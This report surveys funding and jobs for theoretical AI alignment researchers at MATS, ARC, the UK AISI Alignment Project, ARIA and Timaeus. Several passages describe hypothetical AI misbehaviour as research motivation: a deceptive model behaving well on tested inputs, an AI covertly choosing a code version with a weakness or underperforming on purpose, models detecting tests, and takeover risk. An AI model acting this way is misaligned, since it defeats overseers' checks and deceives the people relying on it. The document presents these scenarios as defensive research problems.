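In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others for MATS. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports the results of these anonymous interviews, which lasted between half an hour and two hours. It describes three types of researcher. Connectors originate research agendas, iterators run experiments, and amplifiers know enough of the subject to manage people and projects well.

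Companies and small nonprofits wanted iterators most, while nonprofits with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers more than iterators. Few organisations showed much interest in connectors, though most would have made an exception for an experienced one with a strong record. One of the interviewers later recalled that a typical request was for 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors, which would make connectors 2–3% of new staff.

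The study gives several reasons. A small nonprofit usually exists because one connector founded it to pursue an idea, so it needs people to carry that idea out. The companies had a long backlog of experiments. Funders of independent researchers thought there were plenty of talented applicants, but preferred proposals within a few existing directions to many new agendas. Connectors are also slow to train and hard to spot. Interviewees mostly thought the reliable way to identify a good one was to have several experts talk to the person over weeks.

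Pure theorists had even worse prospects than this suggests. Most connectors can design and run experiments, and yams and colleagues name Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris as examples. In defining technical safety, yams and colleagues favoured theory with a strong experimental basis, and they said in a footnote that there were few openings for anyone doing another kind. So the study measured demand for theorists only indirectly, and it found little demand even for connectors, the group most like them.

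A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is a good one, because a new agenda often needs a new organisation, and interviews with existing organisations miss that need. One of the interviewers replied that they had deliberately said little about founding new groups. The study is therefore good evidence about the jobs a fellow could apply for in 2024, but not about how much new theory the field needed.

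When MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, employers still preferred iterators, though most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable. The interviewer later added that AI companies were starting to look for people who combined the two. Employers complained most about a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Because they had so little time for training, they hired people who could already work alone, and they were most persuaded when a trusted colleague had worked with the candidate. Some said that a three-month project was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. The problem is worse for theoretical projects, because the fellow may have spent half that time learning the background.

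MATS's newest programme, the MATS Residency, starts in early 2027. Each year, up to 30 researchers will get between 6 and 24 months to pursue an ambitious agenda. Applicants need a substantial body of work. Someone with a recent PhD in another subject may qualify, but a new graduate almost certainly won't.

### What happens afterwards

MATS fellows can apply to stay on for 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts succeeded, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The extension pays $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 for a full year, which is more than twice the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. It may be the longest period of secure income available to a theorist.

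Published figures on what fellows do afterwards combine theorists with empirical researchers. MATS reported in November 2026 that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in alignment, transparency or security. Its figure in June was 80%, for those who finished before 2025. The rate for theorists alone could be very different. For example, the overall rate would be 75% if theorists made up 15% of alumni and only 40% of them had stayed in the field, compared with 81% of the others. A theorist who becomes an engineer on a company's safety team also counts as having stayed in the field, despite having left theory.

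MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 doesn't separate theorists from other alumni either. Its 123 respondents chose to take part and were probably doing better than the average alumnus. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three help people get hired without making them better at research, which fits what employers said about trusting people they know.

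Altair's career shows what staying in theory can require. He had worked at several companies, never in academia, and had been around the AI risk community since about 2010. He was a fellow at MIRI and later at MATS, then became an independent researcher. In early 2025 he was teaching himself graduate mathematics and wrote that three years of research had not produced a result. He could have kept his $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund as salary, but was spending it mainly on other people's research. Before the grant arrived, he had paid one future fellow with his own money. By September 2025 Dovetail had a grant from ARIA, the British research agency, and could offer some fellows a full year.

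Altair created his own post, rather than moving from a fellowship into an existing one, after several years of depending on small grants and presumably on savings. Harwood's route was somewhat easier. He went from a physics doctorate to AI Safety Camp and then to Dovetail, where he now helps choose the next fellows.

### More trainees than posts

Rough arithmetic for 2025 supports the common claim that the field trains more theorists than it can employ. If each of MATS's three yearly rounds takes 15 theory fellows, Dovetail takes five people twice a year, and PIBBSS and Iliad add ten a year between them, the total is 65 a year. The broad count based on McAleese's table is 35 employed theorists. Even if only a third of the fellows wanted to stay in theory, the number of posts would have to grow by more than 60% a year to employ them, assuming nobody left. These intake figures are guesses,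 but halving them wouldn't change the conclusion.

The 2024 interviews are consistent with this. Many would-be connectors applied to training programmes but employers wanted few, so yams and colleagues suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced connectors.

But some of those trainees created jobs for theorists. Former MATS fellows co-founded Timaeus and Simplex, and Altair started Dovetail. These three groups accounted for 15 of the 22 full-time equivalents in the narrower count of theorists, although some of Dovetail's five may have been fellows. If MATS had admitted only as many theorists as employers wanted to hire, some of these groups might not exist. Most fellows, though, can't expect to become founders.

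There is also little sign of a surplus of people who are committed to agent foundations and good at it. Dovetail's first advertisement for paid work in the field drew 14 applications, some from people who seemed to be applying for anything related to AI. Altair was still impressed by the best applicants and wished he had more money to give. Kosoy had planned a programme but had no funds to run it. The field has more beginners who need another two or three years of supervision than senior theorists have had time to supervise or donors have had money to support. Resolution, the new employer with the most money, has chosen not to recruit beginners.

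## The Alignment Research Center: how a small employer chooses theorists

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley is one of the few places where a mathematician with no alignment experience can apply for a well-paid theory job. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In 2016, he had been the adviser most hopeful about MIRI's research. ARC has stayed very small, but it has published a lot about its research problems and how it chooses researchers.

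### Explaining a network well enough to predict it

ARC is looking for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which would show why a network behaves as it does in enough detail to predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman gives the simple example of a network that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18, so someone who could only run the network would need about 10^18 random inputs to see one. If they knew about the three conditions, they could measure how often each one holds separately, with about three million inputs in all.

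Real networks are much messier, and Neyman expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm, not a person, would use it to compute an estimate. ARC's standard for this algorithm, the "matching sampling principle", compares it with running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling in this way has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some algorithm can do at least as well in the same computing time without sampling, if it has a good explanation. If the output is yes or no with equal probability, V is 0.25, so an algorithm given the time that 10,000 runs would take should typically be off by no more than 0.005.

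An explanation could give a correct estimate just by containing the answer. ARC therefore asks for estimates of randomly chosen quantities about the same network, because a short explanation can't contain all the answers.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" yet. In an overview that ARC published in June 2026, the physicist Mike Winer illustrates the idea with number theory. Each number below 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. An opinion pollster would estimate the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the two scores should be equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It therefore adds up the scores it has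 checked and treats the rest as averaging zero. Its estimate is 40/2^30, which is practically zero and much closer to the truth.

If the argument were wrong, this estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC is betting that the error would have a reason, which a better explanation could include. The pollster's method is risky because a deceptive model can behave well on every input its developers are likely to try, and those inputs would then be unrepresentative of the rest.

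ARC's research needs mathematicians more than engineers because the main question is whether an algorithm with a certain accuracy and speed exists. Researchers answer it with proofs and counterexamples. ARC rejects an algorithm as soon as somebody can tell a plausible story about how it would eventually fail, so it can rule out most ideas on paper. This is quick, but it may discard methods that would work on real networks.

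Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, is relevant for a more specific reason. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from the code than from running it. If a network's weights were that opaque, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless. Winer instead proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Finding the explanation might then take as much computing as the training itself, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

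A recruit might work on problems like one that ARC solved in 2025, which was to find what fraction of all directions in a high-dimensional space lie within 90 degrees of every direction in a randomly chosen set. For two directions at right angles the answer is a quarter, and for two that are 60 degrees apart it is a third. Random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles to each other, so for 20 of them the answer is around one in a million, and 10,000 random samples would probably include no direction that meets the condition.

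ARC's algorithm starts with a function equal to 1 everywhere. For each direction in turn, it multiplies the current function by one that is 1 on the correct side of that direction and 0 on the other, then replaces the product with the closest low-degree polynomial. The average of the last polynomial is the estimate. With 100 dimensions and time for a million samples, the algorithm can use polynomials of degree 3, because 100³ is a million. Computing the polynomials fast enough was the hard part. ARC had not yet solved the case where a learning algorithm has chosen the directions, which is closer to a trained network.

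### A prize for people who could think like ARC

ARC's first big research problem was eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. For example, an AI might be trained to predict what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the AI may predict a normal picture even though it has worked out that the money is gone. ELK aims to train a "reporter" that tells people what the AI knows. Training might instead produce a reporter that says whatever a person watching the screen would believe, because both reporters give the same answers whenever people can check them.

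In early 2022 ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that survived every counterexample it had thought of so far. Favouring the simplest reporter, for example, fails if translating the AI's knowledge into human terms is more complicated than imitating a human. Favouring the fastest reporter fails if the translation takes more computation than the imitation. Contestants could win by forcing ARC to invent a new counterexample, even if they didn't solve the problem. ARC said in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that a major purpose was to help people learn the problem well enough to start contributing, and encouraged them to ask questions "no matter how 'dumb' they are".

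ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That total was about a year's salary for one researcher in the middle of ARC's pay range. The average prize was about $7,800, and nobody won the largest prize on offer. For that money, ARC got many capable people to work on its problem and saw how each one reasoned.

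Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in the first round and shared another $5,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the summer of 2023 he was on ARC's permanent staff, and he is now its vice-president of research. ARC may have known about Hilton without the contest, since he and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI, so the prize may not be why he was hired. Holden Karnofsky also submitted a strong entry, but he couldn't accept the $15,000 he would have won because he sat on ARC's board.

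### Tests and trial periods

Early in 2022 ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted one or two more. It was open to people with no background in alignment. Candidates had a two-hour remote interview, then spent a day at the office. ARC preferred to follow this with a longer trial for candidates who could manage it. It offered $150,000 to $400,000 a year, or $15,000 a month for interns.

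ARC's 2023 round targeted theorists more directly. ARC wrote that its research had reached concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so it was especially keen on people from those fields, whether or not they had worked on alignment. Candidates took a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, then had a half-hour non-technical call and a day on site. ARC aimed to decide within six weeks of receiving an application, and it paid candidates for their time when it could.

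Most successful applicants would then come for one to three months as visiting researchers, and ARC expected to keep about half of them. Only people whose research record was easy to assess might skip this stage. The salary range was the same as in 2022, and its upper end was well above the top salary, before equity, that Google DeepMind has since advertised in the US. ARC was also exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, which must help when most good candidates are mathematicians from around the world.

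This system avoids much of the trouble that Open Philanthropy had when it judged MIRI by its finished papers. An employer can watch a visitor work on a dozen small problems over ten weeks, and in ARC's field somebody can usually check whether a proof or a counterexample works. But visitors need a mentor's time. They also have to be free for up to three months with only an even chance of a job afterwards, which is easier for a new PhD than for a lecturer with a family.

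In January 2024 ARC paused hiring. It expected to resume in the second half of the year and didn't plan to process expressions of interest before then. The timing was unlucky for theorists elsewhere, because the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI's agent foundations team both closed within the next six months.

By 2025 ARC was recruiting again. Apart from *Returning to ARC* and other recent announcements, its standing offer has hardly changed since. It still looks mainly for visiting researchers, whom it takes year-round, usually for ten weeks. It will consider hiring someone directly into a permanent post but sets much higher requirements.

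| Date | Full-time researchers | Usual trial |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2 (Christiano, Xu) | A day on site, longer if possible |
| Summer 2023 | 3 (Christiano, Xu, Hilton) | 1–3 months as a visitor |
| September 2026 | 5 (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Winer) | About 10 weeks as a visitor |

The last row comes from the staff list on ARC's website on 20 September 2026. The table leaves out ARC's former evaluations team, which became the separate nonprofit METR, as METR's *Paul Christiano* explains. Growing from two people to five in under five years is about 21% a year. This happens to equal McAleese's growth rate for the technical field, but a single resignation would change ARC's rate a great deal. Xu and Neyman are no longer on the list, so some of ARC's hiring has had to replace people who left.

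Many people contribute to ARC's research without a permanent post. ARC credited one recent set of results to researchers, visitors and collaborators, naming six people, none of whom is on the September list. One of them, David Matolcsi, is a former ARC researcher and the critic of ARC's agenda whom Arb Research cites. ARC recommended that its readers look at his posts on the obstacles it faces.

Few of the permanent staff came from alignment research. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, although he came to ARC from OpenAI. Lecomte worked on computational complexity at Stanford, and Winer worked on the physics of magnets and glass. Wu, however, had already done interpretability research.

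A post elsewhere can pay for the trial, as Winer's did. In 2025 he was a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with an official affiliation to ARC, and by September 2026 he was working at ARC full-time. He also recruited others. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is by a physicist who met Winer at a workshop, saw him again when he gave a talk at Yale, and later spent two weeks at ARC. The staff found the visitor small problems suited to statistical physics. Daily work mostly involved arguing over combinatorics at a whiteboard, and ARC seemed to be run much like a university computer science group. It shares its building with 15 to 20 other safety organisations, so visitors also meet other possible employers at lunch.

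MATS provides a more formal way in. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, fellows need mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, and should be open to joining ARC full-time by September 2027. They work in ARC's office, meet a mentor for at least an hour a week and usually try several projects. This effectively gives ARC a trial period, with MATS paying the stipend.

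### Christiano's case for working there

Christiano had been the technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By July 2026 he was ARC's executive director again. He still advises the government one day a week, and in September the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and safety committee.

Christiano explained his decision in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, so that nobody could get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. Most current research tries to influence how models generalise from their training, to stop a misaligned model from doing damage, or to detect misalignment. Christiano thinks the methods within each group could all fail together. For instance, if very capable models always learn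 to pursue whatever training rewards, no adjustment to the details of training will help. If existing methods did break down, researchers would have months or years to find something else, and would spend much of that time on emergencies. He wants a backup plan to be well advanced by then, and considers ARC's the most promising.

The plan assumes that every regular pattern in what a computation does has an explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, and most mathematicians and physicists work as if it were true in their subjects. The plan also assumes that explaining a pattern isn't much harder than finding it. Training finds complex behaviour automatically, by adjusting a network's parameters in small steps, and ARC hopes that a similar search can find the explanations. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not.

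Overall, he estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He expects its work over the next few years to lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These figures are consistent if success would halve the risk and ARC's early work were responsible for 40% of the benefit, since 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.02. A reduction of 0.4 percentage points would be very large for a group of five.

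Christiano also thinks that if ARC's approach fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. This is an advantage over agent foundations, but it makes the job less attractive to someone who would have to move to Berkeley for it.

Christiano feels that the safety community undervalues this type of work. He was recruiting when he wrote that, and the small number of theorists doesn't prove him right, because a project with a 10% chance of success might deserve only a few people. Replying to a reader, he gave one of the main arguments against joining ARC himself, which is that developers haven't come close to pushing existing methods to their limits, so a technically skilled person could also reduce the risk by helping to apply them properly. The reader doubted that any alignment technique now in use could scale much further. If the reader is right, the case for a backup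 to them is stronger than Christiano claims.

Another reader objected that no explanation of a network can show whether it is aligned, because alignment depends on what people wanted and on the situation they were in. Asked a related question, Christiano said that ARC is starting with behaviour it can define precisely, and that he has some ideas about the harder cases but far from a complete account. Winer goes further and thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what a model should be aligned to. He says few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment field well enough to work on it. ARC's hiring probably doesn't help, since its test consists of mathematics and computer science puzzles and is unlikely to identify many philosophers.

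### Hiring since Christiano's return

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC would probably grow rapidly over the next few months. He advertised two posts, neither for a theorist. The chief of staff would manage everything except the direction of research, including hiring. The automation lead would build tools, secure access to models and computing power, and help ARC hand its technical work over to AI as quickly as possible. He planned to start a hiring round for researchers within a few months.

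ARC had already begun to test how much of its research AI could do. In June 2026 it launched a public contest in which entrants write an algorithm that estimates the average output of a random network within a fixed compute budget. Entrants can use any method and as much help from language models as they like. The prize pool was at least $100,000, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to more than $150,000. The first networks had 8 layers of 256 units, and the budget was enough for roughly 65,000 runs of one of them. Simple sampling with that many runs would typically be off by about 1/256 of the output's standard deviation, and the contest rewards entrants for doing better.

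A computer can score these entries, unlike those in the ELK contest. An objective score helps ARC find talented people it doesn't know, but it also makes it easier to give the problem to an AI. ARC might therefore need fewer mathematicians for problems of this kind and more people who can decide which problems are worth scoring.

ARC showed little public sign of rapid growth by late November. The September staff list included one person in operations but no chief of staff or automation lead, and Winer had been working with ARC since before Christiano came back. In November ARC was still inviting applications from researchers, mostly as visitors, but it was only collecting expressions of interest from automation engineers and had no timeline for hiring them. New staff may have accepted offers without appearing on the website yet, and Christiano's "next few months" may not be over.

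The trial system itself would let ARC grow. If each of the five researchers supervised one visitor at a time, ARC could try out about 25 people a year. If it kept half of them, as it expected to in 2023, it would more than triple in size within a year. But ARC would need to find 25 visitors good enough to be worth supervising, and the five researchers would still need time for their own work.

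## The Alignment Project: government grants for theorists

In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme meant to reach many theorists at once and pay them where they already worked. ARC, by contrast, brings theorists to Berkeley and tries them out one at a time. The Alignment Project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million for work on a long list of problems, including a conjecture from ARC.

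### Who put up the money

The project started with £15 million, or about $20 million, from a coalition that included British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, the biggest private donor, funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The new fund was larger than that year's total, although its projects could last up to two years.

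In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the new funding total as £27 million. The programme's leaders left later that year to found the nonprofit Resolution, which puts the total at £30 million.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the £27 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 projects. OpenAI says it had no influence on the selection process and that its money went to proposals reviewers had already vetted. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wants someone to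 do foundational work that would matter if today's dominant methods stop working, which is close to Christiano's case for ARC.

### Problems that an outsider could start on

Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), told users of the proof checker Lean that the Alignment Project aimed to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory working on safety, including people new to the subject (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). UK AISI had deliberately chosen research areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. It sorted the problems by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and in *Our priority research areas* it advises readers to go straight to their own field. Many entries explain why a problem matters, break it into smaller ones and suggest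 what to read.

These disciplines already study how to deal with someone who is cleverer, better informed or hostile. Complexity theorists ask what a weak verifier can learn from a powerful prover that may be lying. Cryptographers design systems to withstand any attacker with limited computing power, and game theorists look for rules that give selfish players reason to behave well. Learning theorists study what training can guarantee. Andrea Lincoln, a Boston University computer scientist whom UK AISI lists as an adviser, thinks provable guarantees suit alignment because a solution has to hold up under optimisation pressure. Tests can find holes in a safety method but can't show that a capable system searching for holes will find none.

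One of the Alignment Project's problems, which it calls "exploitable search", is how to force an AI to choose as if at random among solutions that pass the same tests equally well. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program, and 1,000 different versions would pass all its tests equally well, but five of them contain a weakness that would help somebody break in. An AI that picks at random will deliver one of those five 0.5% of the time, while one that deliberately picks a weak version will deliver one every time, and the tests won't reveal it.

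A researcher would have to find a method of restricting what the solution does, because the AI could get around a restriction on how it is worded. Suppose the company used a hash function, a tool from cryptography that turns any text into a number that looks random. If there are 1,000 possible numbers, the company could accept only a program whose hash is, say, 417. About one of the 1,000 versions would qualify, and it would almost certainly be harmless. But the AI could keep rewording a comment in a harmful version, which changes the hash without changing what the program does, until the hash is 417. This would take 1,000 rewordings on average. The method should also work if the AI deliberately performs badly so that people underestimate how much they need to restrict it.

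A cryptographer can work on this without having any view on whether AI systems will scheme. Some other problems are even closer to ordinary research questions. One concerns prover-estimator debate, in which one AI assigns probabilities to another's claims. The known proof about this method relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. The Alignment Project expected this to be unavoidable and asked for a proof or a counterexample.

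The disadvantage is that a neat problem may not matter much. The theorems about debate assume, among other things, that several independent pieces of evidence support a claim. Suppose an AI offers five arguments, each four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds and treats the arguments as independent will be 99.9% confident in the claim. If all five come from the same source, they count as one, and the right figure is 80%. An academic could publish a faster debate protocol without anyone knowing whether the assumption holds for real arguments. The Alignment Project listed that question too, but it is harder to turn into a theorem.

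### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants began with a short form that allowed up to 500 words to explain the problem, 500 for planned results and a timetable, and 200 for the budget. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and promised an answer a week later. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reading each for 15 minutes would take more than 200 hours, so the reviewers can't have spent long on the mathematics unless there were many of them or they answered late.

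The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 applicants. Each then spent about four weeks improving their plan and budget with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by UK AISI. Sponsors didn't sit on the panel that assessed the final proposals, because they might have favoured projects they had helped to write. Sixty projects received grants, which is 59% of the shortlist but at most 7.5% of all applicants, because the quick first stage eliminated most people. The overall success rate was slightly better than the 5.7% at MATS in the summer of 2026.

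A proposal had to satisfy reviewers that it was relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and that the team could deliver it. UK AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, and it accepted papers as results. But applicants had to describe how others would use their findings, which is easier for someone building a test than for someone trying to prove a theorem.

### What the grants pay for

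The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of the theory projects. Their group uses mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to work out how people could control advanced AI. A developer can build an AI that deliberately forgets information, whereas an employer can't make a human negotiator forget what the other side revealed. In one part of the project, the group will study whether this ability gives people new ways to influence how AI systems behave.

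At Stanford, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the algorithms that train neural networks. An ordinary training algorithm behaves somewhat like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which comes to rest in a valley that is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method that behaves like a ball rolling without friction, which keeps moving and visits different regions according to a known probability distribution. The project will test the method on larger networks and study whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions, so the work combines theory with a good deal of experiment.

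Some of the money went outside universities. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a grant towards an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio is also one of the programme's expert advisers, though reviewers could take conflicts of interest into account under UK AISI's rules.

Professors like these already had salaries, so most of the new jobs are for junior researchers. LSE's *Research Officer in Economic Theory and AI Alignment* and King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Mechanism Design for AI Alignment* (2026) advertise two such posts. Both mention UK AISI without naming the Alignment Project, but their dates and subjects fit the project. OpenAI's contribution pays for a third post, at University College London (UCL), which Lin advertised in *Research Fellow*.

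| University | Work | Salary | Funded until |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSE | Game theory of controlling AI systems that interact with each other and with people | £43,277–£51,714 | 31 December 2027 |
| King's College London | Rules for AI agents that are not perfectly rational | £45,031–£52,514 | 29 February 2028 |
| UCL | How the depth of a network affects what it learns and how it behaves | £45,103–£52,586, plus up to £5,000 | Two years from the start |

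These salaries come to roughly $58,000–$70,000, less than half of ARC's $150,000 minimum. The researchers do have an employer, colleagues and, at LSE, a pension, and neither LSE nor King's College London requires them to teach. But the posts are short. Someone who started at LSE on 1 September 2026, the last permitted date, would have 16 months of guaranteed funding and would need to start looking for another job in less than a year.

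LSE expects the researcher to publish in peer-reviewed economics journals. Publishing there should help the researcher find another academic post, but it also gives them a reason to prefer questions that interest economists over questions that matter for alignment, and the two may not overlap much.

Other grants are quite different in size. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced $165,000 each for two of its researchers, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, to apply statistical methods to misbehaviour and rare failures in AI models for one year, with an option to extend for another. According to ELLIS Institute (2026), a single grant pays five people in Tübingen to do full-time empirical research for two years on whether models can detect that they are being tested.

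If 20 of the 60 projects are mainly theoretical and each pays for one postdoc, the Alignment Project has created 20 posts for theorists. That figure is a guess, but it is nearly as high as the 22 theorists in the narrower count based on McAleese's table, and that count would have left out most of the people in these 20 posts.

### ARIA changes its plans

Another British agency, ARIA, began paying mathematicians earlier. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, over twice the Alignment Project's total. The original plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would approve another system's actions only with a proof that they were safe.

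For a power grid, for example, people and AI systems would write a mathematical model of how the grid responds to switching, and a specification that the voltage must stay within certain limits. An AI would then produce a controller and a proof that, in the model, the controller always meets the specification. A simple program could check the proof. The guarantee would be only as good as the model, so ARIA paid theorists to design languages in which models could represent several kinds of uncertainty. The theorists were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages.

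ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that most of these theorists work at universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn. Many study category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Two, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, are independent researchers, and both still had active projects in September 2026. Several other projects had closed by then, including one on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda.

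ARIA also planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) asked for applications by 1 October 2025, for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Shortly before the deadline, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. He explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and ARIA cancelled the call.

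ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning to mathematical tools. A second reason for the change, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, was that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA turned instead to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, succeeded him. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the theorists' contracts, funding and objectives stayed the same.

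In this programme, rapid progress in AI moved money towards mathematics, whereas at MIRI it had helped persuade the leaders to give up on their theorists. But the tools include a software platform as well as theory, and by September 2026 the programme's only open call was for cybersecurity. A category theorist who had missed the earlier calls could gain little from the £18 million unless an existing team was hiring.

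### Applying without a doctorate or an employer

The Alignment Project didn't formally require a doctorate, but the lead applicant had to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. This ruled out most PhD students as lead applicants, since universities don't usually employ them. Students could join as collaborators and receive money while they worked on the project, but a grant wouldn't cover a full four-year PhD.

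UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) is more encouraging to independent researchers. They could apply alone, and UK AISI said it would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive the money, deciding case by case. These terms seem more welcoming than those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects applicants to find a sponsor first. But UK AISI warned people changing careers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of good work in the field, and it wouldn't pay for training.

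The terms also suited institutions better than individuals. UK AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after a report on progress. A university can pay a researcher's salary while it waits for the money, but a researcher who lives on £4,000 a month would have to find the first £4,000 elsewhere unless the host organisation advanced it. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the funding agreement ended.

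The realistic route for a talented mathematician with only a first degree was to work for a grant winner. Even that was difficult at LSE and UCL, which both wanted applicants who had a doctorate or had nearly finished one. Such a person would have done better to apply to Dovetail, which has taken undergraduates.

### The programme after its leaders left

When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. It still expected this in March, according to its website. Then Irving and others from the alignment team left to found Resolution. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described the programme as closed and a similar one in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. The departures probably explain much of the change, because the alignment team had run the programme, but a budget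 decision could have had the same effect.

The cancellation mattered most to the roughly 740 applicants rejected in 2025, because UK AISI had told them they could revise their proposals and try again. Existing grants should be safer, because the agreements are between the funders and the host institutions and don't depend on who works at UK AISI.

Grantees may still lose some of their advisers. UK AISI had planned to give them regular calls, typically monthly, with a research sponsor. An economist who is new to alignment needs someone to point out when a theorem has stopped being relevant, and the people best able to do that may now work elsewhere. The Alignment Project had partly answered John Wentworth's worry that governments can't tell good alignment research from bad by having specialists choose the problems. UK AISI would have to replace those specialists to run another round equally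 well.

Funding for the LSE and King's College London posts runs out within two months of the end of 2027, when ARIA had planned to finish Safeguarded AI, and the UCL post ends later in 2028. Unless the universities extend these contracts or another funder takes over, many of the theorists whom the British government brought into the field will be looking for work at about the same time.

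## Timaeus and Resolution: a large employer of theorists appears in 2026

In January 2026 Timaeus, the nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, was hiring researchers on contracts that might last only six months. In June its leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to found a much larger nonprofit, Resolution. By September Resolution was offering philosophers at least $236,000 a year.

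### Contracts as long as the grants

McAleese estimated that Timaeus had eight full-time-equivalent staff in 2025. By the spring of 2026, Timaeus described itself as a team of about 20 in Berkeley, Melbourne, London and elsewhere. Its funders included Coefficient Giving and UK AISI.

Timaeus needed both mathematicians and engineers for its two main projects, spectroscopy and patterning. Spectroscopy finds structure inside a network by measuring how its parts respond to slight changes in the data. Patterning reverses this, changing how much weight each piece of training data gets so that a particular structure does or doesn't form. For example, a model used to score another model's answers during training may learn to prefer a certain format, whatever the answer says. Timaeus would like to remove this preference by reweighting the scoring model's training data.

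The January advertisement offered $50 to $100 an hour. Timaeus based this on a salary band of $80,000 to $160,000, plus about 30% because contractors got no health insurance or paid leave. The jobs depended on grants of six months to a year, and Timaeus couldn't promise anything longer until it had confirmed more funding. At the lowest rate, a contractor working full time (2,080 hours a year) would earn $52,000 in six months or $104,000 in a year.

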